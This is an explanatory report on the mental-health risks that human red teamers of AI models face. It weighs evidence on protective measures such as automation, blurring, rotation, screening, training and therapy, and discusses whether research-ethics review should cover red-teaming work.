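Lawsuits help people only after they become ill, and only where the law gives them a claim. A new treaty from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, could change the rules for some contractors before they become ill. Delegates adopted the treaty, Convention No. 193, on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The United States voted against it and the UK abstained.

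The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers people who get work through digital labour platforms, including online work such as data labelling and content moderation. Human Rights Watch does not list red teaming among its examples of covered work, but the convention's definition is broad enough to include it. The platform must use automated decision-making to organise or facilitate the work, so a red teamer who gets tasks from an app would probably qualify, while one who works for a small vendor with human managers might not.

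Article 4 requires governments to take measures to prevent occupational disease among platform workers, whether or not they are employees. Article 5 lets workers leave a situation that they reasonably believe presents "an imminent and serious danger" to their life or health. This right may not help a red teamer whose symptoms build up over months, because any single image may not pose an imminent danger.

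The articles on money are weaker. Governments must ensure a minimum wage for platform workers who are employees, but need only consider one for the rest. Platform contractors must have access to social security on terms no less favourable than those for other contractors, so if a country gives contractors no injury insurance, a red-team contractor there can go without it too. Governments must also ensure that workers are correctly classified as employees or contractors, but Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* notes that this article leaves governments a lot of room for interpretation.

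The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and takes effect a year after the first two do. It therefore cannot protect anyone before June 2027. The delegates also ran out of time to finish non-binding recommendations on how to apply it, so governments that ratify it will have to decide for themselves what preventing occupational disease means for someone who reads disturbing text all day.

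## Which protections reduce the harm

Occupational safety specialists rank protective measures by how little they depend on the worker. Employers should remove a hazard if they can. Otherwise they should reduce people's exposure to it, then organise the work more safely, and leave personal protection, such as masks, until last. In red teaming, the corresponding measures are, in order, automation, tools that make the material milder, better working practices, and training or therapy.

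*The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) recommends a similar order for moderators: prevention, then training to withstand stress, then treatment. Two of the five researchers worked at TaskUs, the vendor that followed its own moderators. The ranking is only a guide to where employers should start, and a measure near the top can still fail. Researchers have tried very few of these measures on red teamers.

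### Letting software do the testing

No developer appears to have published what share of its red teaming it automates in 2026, but companies describe using both automated and human testing. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes "extensive use" of automated red teaming alongside human testers, with Gemini models both writing the attacks and judging the answers. OpenAI's recent system cards also describe both kinds of testing. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists dozens of automated methods, but that number reflects research activity, and companies may use few of them.

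A single percentage could also mislead. Suppose the testers in Ofcom's hypothetical case wrote 100 requests and a model turned them into 10,000 variants. The model would have produced 99% of the attempts, but the testers might still have read all the worst answers.

Automated red-teaming is often more effective than human red-teaming, as well as safer. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a research survey, concludes that attacks written by models now succeed more often and are more varied than those written by people. People still sometimes do better on tasks that need creativity, according to *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025).

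If software writes the prompts and people still score the answers, those people may read more than before. Someone also has to check the software. One content worker told Zhang and colleagues about asking a model four times which of 100 terms were sexual, and wondered what to do if the four answers differed. Social media platforms can automatically remove known images by comparing uploads with a database. This spares moderators from seeing the same image again, but it would help red teamers less because a model usually produces something new.

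Pendse and colleagues suspect that automation will leave people with the material that software handles badly, and that this material will be more disturbing than what they see now. Some indirect evidence supports the idea that the remaining cases will be rarer. According to *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), safety datasets contain few or no examples of some unwanted behaviours, so tools that depend on those datasets probably miss them. A red-teaming model trained on feedback from a typical safety filter may produce only attacks that elicit profanity. A participant in Ren and colleagues' study also said that human experts have to write the first examples in any field where no data exist.

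The cases that software leaves to people may not be more disturbing than the ones it handles. Safety filters have covered gore and pornography for years, and a subtle stereotype may be harder for software to recognise than a mutilated body. Child abuse could be an exception, because the law restricts who can hold the examples needed to train a filter. Developers may also want a person to confirm the most serious failures.

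Nobody seems to have compared what red teamers read before and after their employer automated part of the work. Automation could reduce the number of severe answers they read even if it made the average answer worse. For example, a tester might read 100 answers a day, 10 of them severe. If software takes over 80 of the mild answers and five of the severe ones, she reads five severe answers a day instead of 10, although they now make up a third of what she reads instead of a tenth. But if her employer then gives her 100 answers a day of the new mixture, she reads about 33 severe ones.

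*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) argues that content moderation platforms used automation to process more content faster and expected moderators to keep up without more support. Software that wrongly flagged harmless posts could also add to their queues. The paper is a commentary with no new data, and it says only that automation "potentially contributed" to harsher treatment of moderators. Still, the example suggests that a developer that automates red-teaming to protect people should also cap how much those people read.

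### Making the material milder

Facebook lets its moderators blur images or view them in black and white. This could plausibly help, since colour and detail make pictures more arousing. In experiments that Steiger and colleagues review, students found blurred and smaller pictures less vivid and less arousing, and blurring also reduced sweating, a bodily sign of arousal. But a weaker reaction in the moment helps moderators mainly if it leads to fewer symptoms later.

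Two studies of moderation gave partly encouraging results. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested altered images on moderators at Google, and Das and colleagues tested several kinds of blur on people doing mock moderation. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) then reported two larger experiments, run from Flinders University in Australia on Americans recruited online, few of whom had ever moderated content.

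| Study | Design | Greyscale | Blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karunakaran and Ramakrishan | Two weeks of normal images, then two weeks of greyscale (76 people) or blurred ones (37) | More positive mood, same negative mood | Less positive mood, same negative mood |
| Das and colleagues | Six groups, with no blur, fixed blur or adjustable blur | Not tested | More positive mood with a slider to adjust the blur |
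| Flinders, first experiment | 309 people, assigned at random to normal, greyscale or blurred images | No effect on mood, anxiety or intrusive memories | No effect on mood, anxiety or intrusive memories |
| Flinders, second experiment | 365 people who chose their format | No benefit | No benefit |

In both Flinders experiments, participants judged whether 32 images broke Facebook's rules. Twenty-four showed disturbing content, including dead bodies, torture and self-harm. Participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind. Their mood and anxiety worsened by similar amounts regardless of the format.

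Judging by these results, this kind of blur is unlikely to reduce intrusive memories by a useful amount. The blurred group had about 42% more of them than the group that saw normal images, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% fewer to more than twice as many. The greyscale result is less decisive, since it is compatible with a reduction of up to a quarter.

Several differences could explain why the earlier studies were more positive. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan's moderators all saw normal images first, so they knew what had changed and may have expected to feel better. Das and colleagues let some people adjust each image, whereas the Flinders participants had one setting for the whole task. Lewitzka and colleagues think the sense of control from adjusting images may have improved people's mood. Control is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Steiger and colleagues report that negative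 emotion in the Das study was lowest with a hover tool and with a fixed blur, and the fixed blur gave people no control.

The Flinders task took about 35 minutes, so neither Flinders experiment could show whether greyscale helps someone who looks at such images for months.

Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that people may imagine what they cannot see. Participants who saw blurred images reported trying hard to picture the details, although the experiments could not show that this caused any memories. If the explanation is right, blurring could be even less useful to red teamers, who often know what a blurred image shows because they requested it.

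In the second experiment, 70% of people chose normal images, mostly because they wanted to judge them accurately. About two-thirds of those who chose greyscale said it softened the impact, yet their mood and anxiety worsened as much as everyone else's. People who chose altered images also found their intrusive memories more distressing. They may have been more sensitive to begin with, which could have hidden any benefit from the alteration. The first experiment avoided this problem by assigning people at random, and it showed no benefit either.

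Workers' own ratings are weak evidence that a tool protects them. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, content workers rated speed controls for video and audio 4.1 out of 5 and automatic warnings 3.9, but these tools may make the work more bearable without preventing symptoms.

Blurring might also make people worse at the job. The Flinders groups all recognised about 13.5 of 14 clear violations, but the researchers had chosen blur levels that left the images recognisable and had excluded anyone who missed more than three. For *Content Moderators’ Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online* (2023), Spence, Harrison and colleagues interviewed 11 moderators who handled child sexual abuse material. Those who discussed blurring software rejected it because they might miss something. Red teamers who score the severity of images would have the same problem.

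The interviewees preferred to shrink the image and turn off the sound. One put the effect of a video at "maybe five per cent" without the voice and 105 per cent with it. Nobody seems to have tested muting in an experiment with moderators. Someone who red-teams a speaking model could read a transcript first and listen only when the voice matters. These measures help little when people test chatbots by text, as most of the red teamers in the published studies did.

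### Changing how the team works

Studies of moderators give employers some reason to keep people away from disturbing material on most days, but they do not support any particular limit on hours. A time limit protects people only if their workload shrinks too. A tester who has to score 60 videos in three hours instead of six sees the same material with less time to recover between videos.

Pendse and colleagues suggest rotating red teamers between different kinds of project, an idea they take from advice to vary social workers' caseloads. Spence and DeMarco also recommend rotation and compulsory breaks for moderators. Rotation spreads disturbing material among more people without reducing the total. For example, someone who tests a model for violent content five days a week could share the task with four colleagues so that each does it one day a week. This helps if most of the harm comes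 from daily exposure, as Spence and DeMarco's survey results weakly suggest, but if a single terrible image can be enough to cause harm, it puts five people at risk instead of one.

Telling red teamers what resulted from their work takes little effort. Most of the moderators in the interviews never learned what happened to the cases they reported, and one thought that people who could link their work to a rescued child or an arrest would "survive in that area a lot longer". Surveys of moderators and police officers also link feedback with better mental health. Pendse and colleagues propose telling red teamers which safety features resulted from their work. A developer could also send testers a monthly list of the flaws they reported, marked as fixed, waiting or left alone. The list may demoralise testers if most flaws are left alone, but the developer would then need to address the lack of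 fixes.

The freedom to refuse a task also matters, but *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports that crowdwork platforms give workers few ways to anticipate or avoid distressing tasks.

The interviewees valued their colleagues above almost everything else. Colleagues understood the material, told them their reactions were normal and took over when someone could not face an image. One red teamer in Zhang and colleagues' study similarly liked group therapy because others had "the same or similar experiences". Pendse and colleagues recommend paying current and former moderators to act as peer advocates for red teamers.

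The evidence for peer support comes from interviews and surveys, where people may talk more because they have fewer symptoms, rather than the reverse. Talking can also expose the listener to the material. Several interviewees kept details from friends and partners for fear of disturbing them. Colleagues could reduce this risk by describing how an image affected them without describing the image. Freelancers who work alone at home may have no colleagues to talk to unless the vendor puts them in touch.

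### Screening applicants

Some employers try to hire people who can bear the work. TaskUs gives applicants a psychological test meant to predict how well they will perform and how likely they are to suffer. Savio and colleagues followed only people TaskUs had hired, so they could not tell whether the rejected applicants would have become ill.

One study has screened red teamers for symptoms of trauma. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 people who had attended less prestigious universities in South Korea and had them test language models for prejudice against such graduates. Applicants had to have experienced this prejudice. The researchers rejected seven applicants who reported signs of hyperarousal on a trauma questionnaire and told them where to find counselling.

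After a session of two hours or more, the 20 participants reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, but also a stronger sense of agency. All of them had passed the screening, so people who pass can still find the work stressful. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether screening protected anyone.

A screening test with reasonable accuracy would still reject many people who would have been fine. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants would become ill, and a test flags seven of them and a fifth of the other 90. The employer would reject 25 people, 18 of them needlessly, and three of the 75 it hired would still become ill. The rate of illness among those hired would fall from 10% to 4%, but the employer might then treat the remaining cases as personal weakness and neglect the working conditions.

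Screening can also discriminate. PTSD is about twice as common in women as in men, so a questionnaire about trauma symptoms would probably exclude more women. It would also exclude many survivors of abuse and racism, whose knowledge can make them especially good testers. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to ask about mental illness before making a job offer. After the offer, an employer that rejects someone because of a disability must show that the reason is job-related and necessary for the business. The Act does not protect most independent contractors. The UK's Equality Act 2010 also restricts health questions before a job offer.

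Asking workers privately which subjects they want to avoid carries less risk of discrimination. A red teamer interviewed by Zhang and colleagues similarly wanted employers to ask new workers what they were comfortable with and offer them other assignments. Reassignment lets a survivor of sexual assault keep the job and test for fraud or racism instead.

### Resilience training

TaskUs has the best-documented programme for moderators. Its coaches and mental health professionals use games, role plays and discussion to teach moderators how to calm their bodies, control their attention and handle their emotions. Moderators attend during paid working time, and attendance was 80–90%. Among participants in an earlier version, run during the COVID-19 pandemic, burnout and secondary traumatic stress did not worsen between their second week and third month in the job.

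Savio and colleagues surveyed moderators on the newer version of the programme over 18 months, though only 131 of the 311 completed a third survey, on average about 11 months after their first. Secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly. Among the 131, burnout rose from 16.9 to 18.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, still in the low range. Satisfaction from helping people fell from 45.2 to 43.6 on the same scale. Resilience, which the programme was meant to build, also fell slightly.

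The researchers also describe general stress as stable, but the evidence for that is weak. They added the stress questionnaire late, and nobody completed it at both the beginning and the end. The group average rose from 12.0 to 13.8 and then to 15.1 out of 40, partly because different people answered each time.

The study had no control group, so nobody can tell whether the programme kept secondary traumatic stress stable. Stress would also have looked stable if the work did little harm, or if people left when they became ill. TaskUs has a commercial interest in the result, although the researchers it employs did not run the sessions.

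Savio and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to withhold the programme from some moderators. Their argument would be stronger if anyone knew that the programme worked. TaskUs could give everyone the usual counselling and randomly choose who starts the training in the first month and who starts in the fourth. The researchers suggest comparing different versions or amounts of training.

Even measures that sound kind need testing. In a study that Savio and colleagues cite, moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported higher stress. Pendse and colleagues suggest reminding red teamers of the creative and positive things people make with AI. This might encourage them, or it might irritate them in the same way.

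Playing the video game Tetris has better experimental support. In 2009, Emily Holmes and colleagues showed 40 volunteers a distressing film. Those who played Tetris half an hour later had fewer intrusive memories over the next week than those who did not. A later trial with 71 people who had been in road accidents had a similar result. The game may work by competing with the images for the same mental resources. Neither study involved people who see new distressing material every day at work, so it is unknown whether the benefit would last for them.

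### Counselling and therapy

In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had less secondary trauma than those who didn't, but not significantly less general distress. This contrast is easy to exaggerate because, judging by the published statistics, the result for secondary trauma was modest (p = 0.036) and the one for distress narrowly missed significance (p ≈ 0.07). An earlier survey by the same team found no link between use of services and either outcome.

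Such surveys could underestimate the value of counselling, because people often seek it when they already feel bad, or overestimate it, if the people harmed most avoid it. At this company, 61% of moderators said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health.

Concern about confidentiality had a much stronger link with symptoms than use of services did. About three in ten moderators had at least some concern that the service was not confidential, and they had more distress, more secondary trauma and lower wellbeing. By a calculation from the published figures, this concern accounted for about 16% of the variation in distress that the other questions in the model left unexplained. Use of services accounted for about 3% of the equivalent variation in secondary trauma.

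Fear that an employer will learn what they tell a counsellor may cause people stress or stop them from speaking frankly. Very distressed people also have more to lose if their employer finds out. Some moderators have reason to worry, since Steiger and colleagues mention news reports that companies pressured counsellors to reveal what moderators told them. An employer could pay an outside therapist and receive only the total number of sessions.

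The interviewees wanted a therapist with experience of people who view child abuse material. They held back with other therapists, partly because they feared traumatising them. They also preferred compulsory individual sessions. Making sessions compulsory removes the stigma of asking for help, but people should be free to talk about things other than work, such as football. One worker in Zhang and colleagues' study complained that the company's therapy sessions excluded problems from outside work.

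Requiring people to discuss the trauma itself would be a mistake. A 2002 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that a single debriefing session after a traumatic event did not prevent PTSD. In one of the trials, PTSD was more common a year later among people who had been debriefed. Many randomised trials, however, support psychological treatment for people who already have PTSD or depression. Steiger and colleagues note that severe illness may need more care than a workplace service can give.

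### Leaving the role behind

Pendse and colleagues recommend two techniques to red teamers that actors already use. In de-roling, actors remind themselves who they are apart from the character. In debriefing, they discuss with others how it felt to play the part. The Cochrane review covered a different kind of debriefing, which dealt with real events such as accidents and assaults.

An actor may imagine the character as a separate person and sort out which traits are the character's and which are their own. Some also do this in a separate room, so that they walk away from the part when they leave. A red teamer who works from home could log in under a different username to play a malicious user and log out when finished. Pendse and colleagues also describe journalists who put on an imaginary raincoat before looking at violent footage. Moderators in the interviews used their commute or the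 last half hour of the day to separate work from home.

Pendse and colleagues cite no trials of these techniques, and nobody appears to have tested them on red teamers. The techniques cost little and seem unlikely to hurt anyone. Researchers could easily test them by randomly assigning some testers to do a ten-minute exercise after each session and asking all testers each week about guilt, shame and intrusive memories. If playing the malicious user is what makes red teaming distinctively harmful, the exercise should reduce guilt and shame more than fear.

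### A protocol for one team

Suppose a developer employs eight people to test an image and video generator, partly for violent content. The protocol below is a judgement about what such a team could reasonably do now. A measure is rated "moderate" if randomised trials in other groups support it, "weak" if surveys or interviews do, and "untested" if the case for it rests on reasoning or on practice in other jobs.

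| Measure | Evidence that it protects people | Use with red teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Software writes variants and sorts the answers, and people read a capped number | Untested | Automation is common, but nobody has measured its effect on health |
| Each person tests violent content on at most two days a week | Weak | Not tested |
| Sessions last two hours at most, with a break halfway and a smaller target | Weak for shorter exposure, untested for this limit | Not tested |
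| Videos open small, paused and muted | Weak | Not tested |
| Blur and greyscale are optional | Two experiments found no benefit | Not tested |
| Anyone can skip a subject or hand over an item | Weak | Anthropic's crowdworkers could avoid subjects, but there was no comparison group |
| Testers get a monthly list of what the developer fixed | Weak | Not tested |
| The team meets weekly in paid time to discuss reactions without graphic details | Weak | One red teamer praised group therapy |
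| Testers do a ten-minute exercise to leave the role | Untested | Not tested |
| Testers can play Tetris after a disturbing image | Moderate for intrusive memories in the following week | One occasional red teamer found it sufficient |
| An outside specialist offers confidential therapy | Moderate for treating illness, weak for preventing it | Five of nine red teamers in one survey had used professional support, with no results reported |
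| New testers privately name subjects to avoid, and there is no psychological test | Untested | One study screened for trauma symptoms but did not test whether this helped |

The time limits are expensive because each person does less testing. Eight people who each test for violent content two hours a day, two days a week, provide 32 hours of testing a week, less than one full-time tester would. If the developer needs more, it can train more people, automate more of the testing, or postpone the release. Longer sessions would be cheaper, but they would remove the protection that the limits were meant to provide.

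## Whether red teaming should go through research-ethics review

A developer can adopt every protection in that protocol, or none, without asking anyone outside the company, but a university usually needs an ethics board's approval before showing disturbing pictures to volunteers. Red teaming falls between the two, because testers do a job but also produce data that researchers sometimes study. Whether a board has to approve it depends mainly on whom the data describe and who pays for the project. The amount of disturbing material that testers read matters much less, at least until a board is reviewing the project.

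### When the US rules apply

In the United States, ethics boards get most of their authority from the Common Rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1991 and substantially revised in 2017. The revised version was still current in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The rule requires a board to review a project only if it meets three conditions.

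US federal rules require ethics review of a red-teaming project only if it is research, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Testing and evaluation can count as research, so calling a project a test doesn't exempt it. The rule doesn't define "generalizable", and Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College advises each institution to set its own standard. The term usually means that the results should apply beyond the people or place studied. A study of which kinds of tester find the most flaws would probably qualify, but a report on how often one chatbot encouraged self-harm before its launch probably wouldn't.

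The project must also involve a human subject, meaning a living person about whom the researcher obtains information. The researcher may interact with that person and use or study the information gained, or may work with private records that identify them.

Finally, a federal agency must conduct, fund or regulate the research, or the institution must have promised to follow the rule regardless. Institutions that use money from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to study people make that promise in writing. Some apply similar standards to all their work. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Institutional Authority for Human Research Protection*, for example, commits the university to equivalent protections for research without federal money. An AI developer that pays for its own tests may not have made such a promise.

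Someone paid to test a product will therefore usually fall outside the rule on all three grounds: the developer wants to fix one model, the results describe that model, and the funding is private.

Publishing the results doesn't necessarily change this. HHS tells hospitals that checking whether a known procedure has reduced prescription errors is not research, even if they intend to publish the results. A project can also be research when nobody plans to publish it. The HHS guidance is not binding and predates the revised rule, but the University of Illinois' *Quality Improvement/Quality Assurance (QI/QA)* extends it to education and community projects. By the same reasoning, describing a product test in a system card does not make it research.

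Even research on human subjects can be exempt. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", such as having adults solve puzzles or play an online game. These must be brief and harmless, and the researcher must have no reason to expect that participants will find them offensive. Red teaming for racist abuse is very unlikely to meet these conditions. Surveys and interviews have a separate exemption, so a study that only asked red teamers about their sleep might be exempt even if one that had them do the testing was not.

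### Information from testers and information about them

Crowdworkers are hard to classify because the same person can work for a research team and later be its subject. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, distinguish between information from a worker and information about the worker. Only the second kind makes the worker a human subject. Someone who marks the verbs in a text, for example, supplies information about language.

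They defend this by comparing crowdworkers to researchers. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves. A crowdworker who does the same task should therefore have the same status, as an extra member of the research team. Otherwise, anyone who supplied information to a study would be a subject, including every research assistant.

The argument applies easily to red teaming. If a salaried engineer who attacks a model is part of the team, so is a contractor who follows the same instructions.

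An experiment by Kaushik and colleagues shows when crowdworkers become research subjects rather than staff. One group earned $0.15 for each question they wrote about a passage. Another group earned the same rate, plus $0.15 for each question that a model answered wrongly. The workers were subjects because the researchers compared the two sets of questions to learn how the set-up affected what people wrote. If the researchers had only wanted a list of the model's mistakes, the same workers writing the same questions would have been staff.

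Ethics boards differ on whether a study needs review if it collects information from people but is not about them. Kaushik and colleagues found that Whittier College's board might not review interviews about things or policies, such as canteen menus. Loyola University's guidance covered any project that interviewed, surveyed or observed people and would publish its data. A red-teaming study intended for publication could therefore need approval at one university but not at another.

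Few computer scientists seem to have asked a research-ethics board. Of 703 papers that used crowdworkers at leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020, 14 mentioned a board's approval or exemption. Other teams may have had approval without mentioning it, and many probably didn't need it.

Kaushik and colleagues also describe two ways around review. A team can collect data from workers, study only the model, and publish the anonymised data for others to use in studying the workers. Or the team can do both studies itself but submit them to the board separately. In either case, there may be no requirement to check how the researchers treated the workers while collecting the data.

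In their example, which is close to red teaming, Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers in 2020 to draw unsafe replies out of a chatbot and used the results to train safer models. On the strict view, these workers were not research subjects. But the team also sorted the workers' messages by type of offensive language, and other researchers could use such data to infer which workers were good at racist abuse or inclined to it.

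To close the gaps, Kaushik and colleagues want the rule to cover researchers who release such information as well as those who study it. They also want boards to review related studies together. The definition in force in April 2026 did not include their proposed change.

Anonymising the data may protect workers less than it seems to. In one study that Kaushik and colleagues cite, a model learned to predict which anonymous crowdworker had written a given text. A red teamer who draws on her own experience of abuse in her prompts could be even easier to identify.

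The distinction between "from" and "about" has a larger weakness as a guide to who needs protection, because it depends on what researchers do with the information. Reading a torture scene is just as unpleasant for a tester whom nobody studies. Kaushik and colleagues accept that people outside the definition can still face risks, but look to employment and safety law to protect them. Their funders included Amazon, which owns Mechanical Turk and so has an interest in how researchers must treat its workers, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

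Australia's National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research uses a broader definition, covering research "with or about" people. A university team that hires crowdworkers to red-team a model for a published study could therefore be doing research with people, even if every result describes the model. A board might still decide that the crowdworkers were staff rather than participants. As in the United States, the obligation to seek review comes mainly from funding conditions and institutional policies, so a company testing its own product would normally not need it.

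Where testers live may matter less than where the researchers work. The Flinders University board in Australia reviewed the experiments on blurred images, although the participants were Americans recruited online. The Common Rule likewise covers federally funded research in other countries.

### Three cases

The table applies the US rule to three projects.

| Project | Is it research? | Are the testers subjects? | Must a board review it? |
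|---|---|---|---|
| A company has contractors attack its chatbot before launch and gives the results to its engineers | No | No | No |
| A university has people attack a chatbot, records their demographics and reactions, and compares groups | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has federal money or the university's policy requires it |
| A public event publishes its volunteers' conversations with several chatbots | Depends on its aim | Not if the organisers study only the chatbots | Probably not |

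The contractors would become research subjects if the company also wanted to learn something general about people. For example, it might randomly give half of them shorter sessions, ask everyone about intrusive memories, and plan to publish the result. If the money were private, the rule still wouldn't require a review. The company could run a useful but risky study of its own workers with no outside check, unless another law or its own policy required one.

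In the university's project, the testers become subjects when the analysis uses information about them, for example to see whether women were more upset than men. Recording demographics does not by itself make them subjects, because researchers collect some personal details just to pay people. By this standard, the graduates in the South Korean study were also subjects, since it had them test models for prejudice against people like themselves and recorded their stress. Kaushik and colleagues write that only a board can certify such a project as exempt. The regulation is less explicit, but leaving the decision to the researchers would defeat much of its purpose.

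The public event is the hardest to classify. Researchers elsewhere have since used the conversations from the 2023 DEF CON event. One team at Google DeepMind compared 3,883 of them with 3,767 from Anthropic's crowdworkers to see which topics testers focused on. This comes close to studying the testers, but the team never interacted with them, and if it could not identify them, they were not its human subjects under the US definition. This is the first of the two gaps that Kaushik and colleagues describe.

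If an event like this counted as covered research, the exemption for benign interventions could not apply to the children who took part, and the organisers would generally need their parents' permission. A board would probably have raised this before anything else, including the quality of the therapists.

### What published projects have done

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) reports a red-teaming study that a Google DeepMind team ran with approval from an ethics committee. The team recruited 313 people, of whom 225 attacked a text model and 286 scored conversations, so about 198 did both. They produced 8,360 conversations in January 2024. Their instructions specified which rule to get the model to break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which racial or gender group to target.

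The Google DeepMind team gave testers breaks and chances to opt out during the task. It paid them for their time, at a local living wage, so they had no reason to rush. US rules probably didn't require Google DeepMind to seek ethics approval, because it is a private company, but the testers were plainly research subjects, since the team studied them as well as the model.

The team wanted to know whether people from a targeted group are better at finding and judging abuse of that group. Members of each group carried out half the attacks on that group, and outsiders carried out the other half. Their success rates did not differ significantly. Among the people scoring the results, members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders.

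Review boards are supposed to weigh risks against benefits, so a board reviewing the next such study could use this result. If people's own experience improves the scoring but not the attacks, researchers have less reason to ask them to write abuse of their own group. The result doesn't settle the question, because the detailed instructions may have left little room for personal knowledge, and a study can miss a real difference.

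The main text of the *STAR* paper covers the approval in half a sentence and doesn't say who was on the committee or whether the committee asked for any changes. Readers therefore can't tell whether the rest breaks came from the review or were already planned. Anthropic reported even less in 2022, when its review was informal.

Review boards can classify parts of the same project differently. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports a study in which ordinary users tried out possible designs, and a heuristic evaluation in which evaluators checked a product's design against a list of principles. The committee at ICSI, a computer science institute in Berkeley, ruled that the user study was exempt and that the evaluation was not human-subjects research. A red teamer who examines a chatbot for flaws has more in common with the evaluators than with the users, but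 is more likely to find the work distressing than someone evaluating a feedback button.

Some researchers get consent even when they don't need ethics approval. In *CausalT5k* (2026), students who helped build a set of test questions gave explicit consent and could withdraw at any time. The guidelines of the students' institution did not require review, even though the paper reports aggregate information about what the students studied. The students were not red teaming, but the same arrangement would suit many mild red-teaming projects.

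*Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2025) describes an event at a cancer institute in Boston in November 2024, where 42 invited experts spent two hours trying to make AI models reproduce copyrighted material. The published results described what they extracted. On the strict view, these experts were not research subjects, and a review would have had little to protect them from. Requiring review for every red-teaming project that ends in a publication would therefore cover many harmless projects but miss unpublished tests involving violent video.

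Ren and colleagues needed their university's approval and signed consent forms for their interviews in China. Interviewing people about red teaming thus required a review that the Common Rule would not normally require for red teaming itself.

### What 32 images required

The contrast is sharper with the experiments at Flinders University, where Lewitzka and colleagues needed approval from the ethics committee before they could show volunteers 32 images, most of them disturbing. They warned the volunteers about the content, obtained their consent, told them they could withdraw at any point, and debriefed them afterwards.

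The same researchers cite an estimate that moderators assess between 700 and 2,000 items a day. A moderator working at that rate over an eight-hour shift would get through 32 items in about eight to 22 minutes. Many of these items are milder than the ones in the experiment, and the estimate is several years old. But Gauthier and colleagues also write of hundreds or even thousands a day, so the difference in scale is real.

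Fourteen working moderators told the Flinders team that its task accurately reflected their job. A company can employ someone in that job for years without the ethics board approval that the university needed to simulate it for half an hour.

Employers sometimes offer similar protections. TaskUs discusses the work with applicants and asks them to acknowledge what it involves, according to Savio and colleagues. But nobody independent has to approve what an employer offers. A moderator who leaves also loses a job, whereas a Flinders participant could lose at most half an hour's pay.

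There are reasons to treat experiments more strictly than content moderation. The Flinders researchers upset people on purpose, to gain knowledge that would not benefit those people directly. Ethics boards exist because earlier researchers abused that kind of power. A moderator is distressed as a side effect of useful work, and has a salary and, in principle, the protection of employment law. These reasons explain why review began with research, but they don't make an image of a dead body less distressing to a moderator.

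The comparison is looser for red teamers, who mostly work with text and see fewer harmful items per hour. But a developer that commissions red teaming decides how much harmful material people produce and read, as the Flinders experimenters did, whereas a moderator's employer has to deal with whatever the public uploads. A review board could therefore ask whether the developer would learn as much from 50 examples of a failure as from 500.

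### Objections to review

The most obvious drawback of ethics review is delay. If a board takes six weeks and the developer has two weeks to test a model, the developer might have to test less or release the model late. With less testing, flaws that testers would have found could hurt users.

A board could, however, approve a year's programme rather than each test separately. The programme would set the topics and maximum hours and guarantee the right to refuse, and the board would review it again only if something important changed, such as a move from text to video. Kaushik and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which related studies are reviewed together. The first approval would still take time, which would be harder on a small charity than on a large developer.

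Emergencies need their own procedure. The Common Rule lets researchers change an approved project without waiting for approval if they must remove an immediate danger to the subjects, but it has no equivalent for danger to a product's users. A voluntary scheme could let experienced testers begin at once when a released model is hurting people, as long as the developer tells the board within a few days.

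Boards may also know too little about red teaming. A panel used to reviewing blood tests and classroom surveys may not realise that a model without safeguards will produce far more disturbing output than the finished product. It might approve a dangerous plan, or protect people clumsily by excluding anyone with a history of trauma.

The rule already partly addresses this problem. A board must have at least five members with varied backgrounds, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. It can also invite outside experts, who advise but do not vote. A board for red teaming could include a clinician who treats trauma and someone who has done red teaming. The board would still be guessing about the size of the risk, because nobody has measured it, but it could require the developer to monitor how testers are doing and change the conditions if people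 became ill.

Kaushik and colleagues raise the most serious objection, that workers should be protected through workplace law rather than ethics review. Employers control red teamers' hours, topics and pay every day, whereas an ethics board mostly sees documents. Safety inspectors can impose penalties and courts can award compensation, but an ethics board can do neither. Treating ordinary staff as research subjects might also let an employer point to a signed consent form instead of making the work safer.

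This argument is right about who should carry the main responsibility, but it works less well for people whom workplace law leaves out. Many red teamers are contractors without injury insurance, US safety law mainly addresses physical harm, and volunteers at a public event may have no employer at all. Stronger workplace protection would be the better remedy for paid testers. Until they have it, an independent check before a project starts would give them protection that the law does not, without necessarily calling them research subjects.

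Approval can also become a formality. A developer that chooses and pays the members of a board can expect few refusals, and testers may trust a project more than they should because a board has approved it. Few outsiders can check the boards' decisions, since companies rarely publish them.

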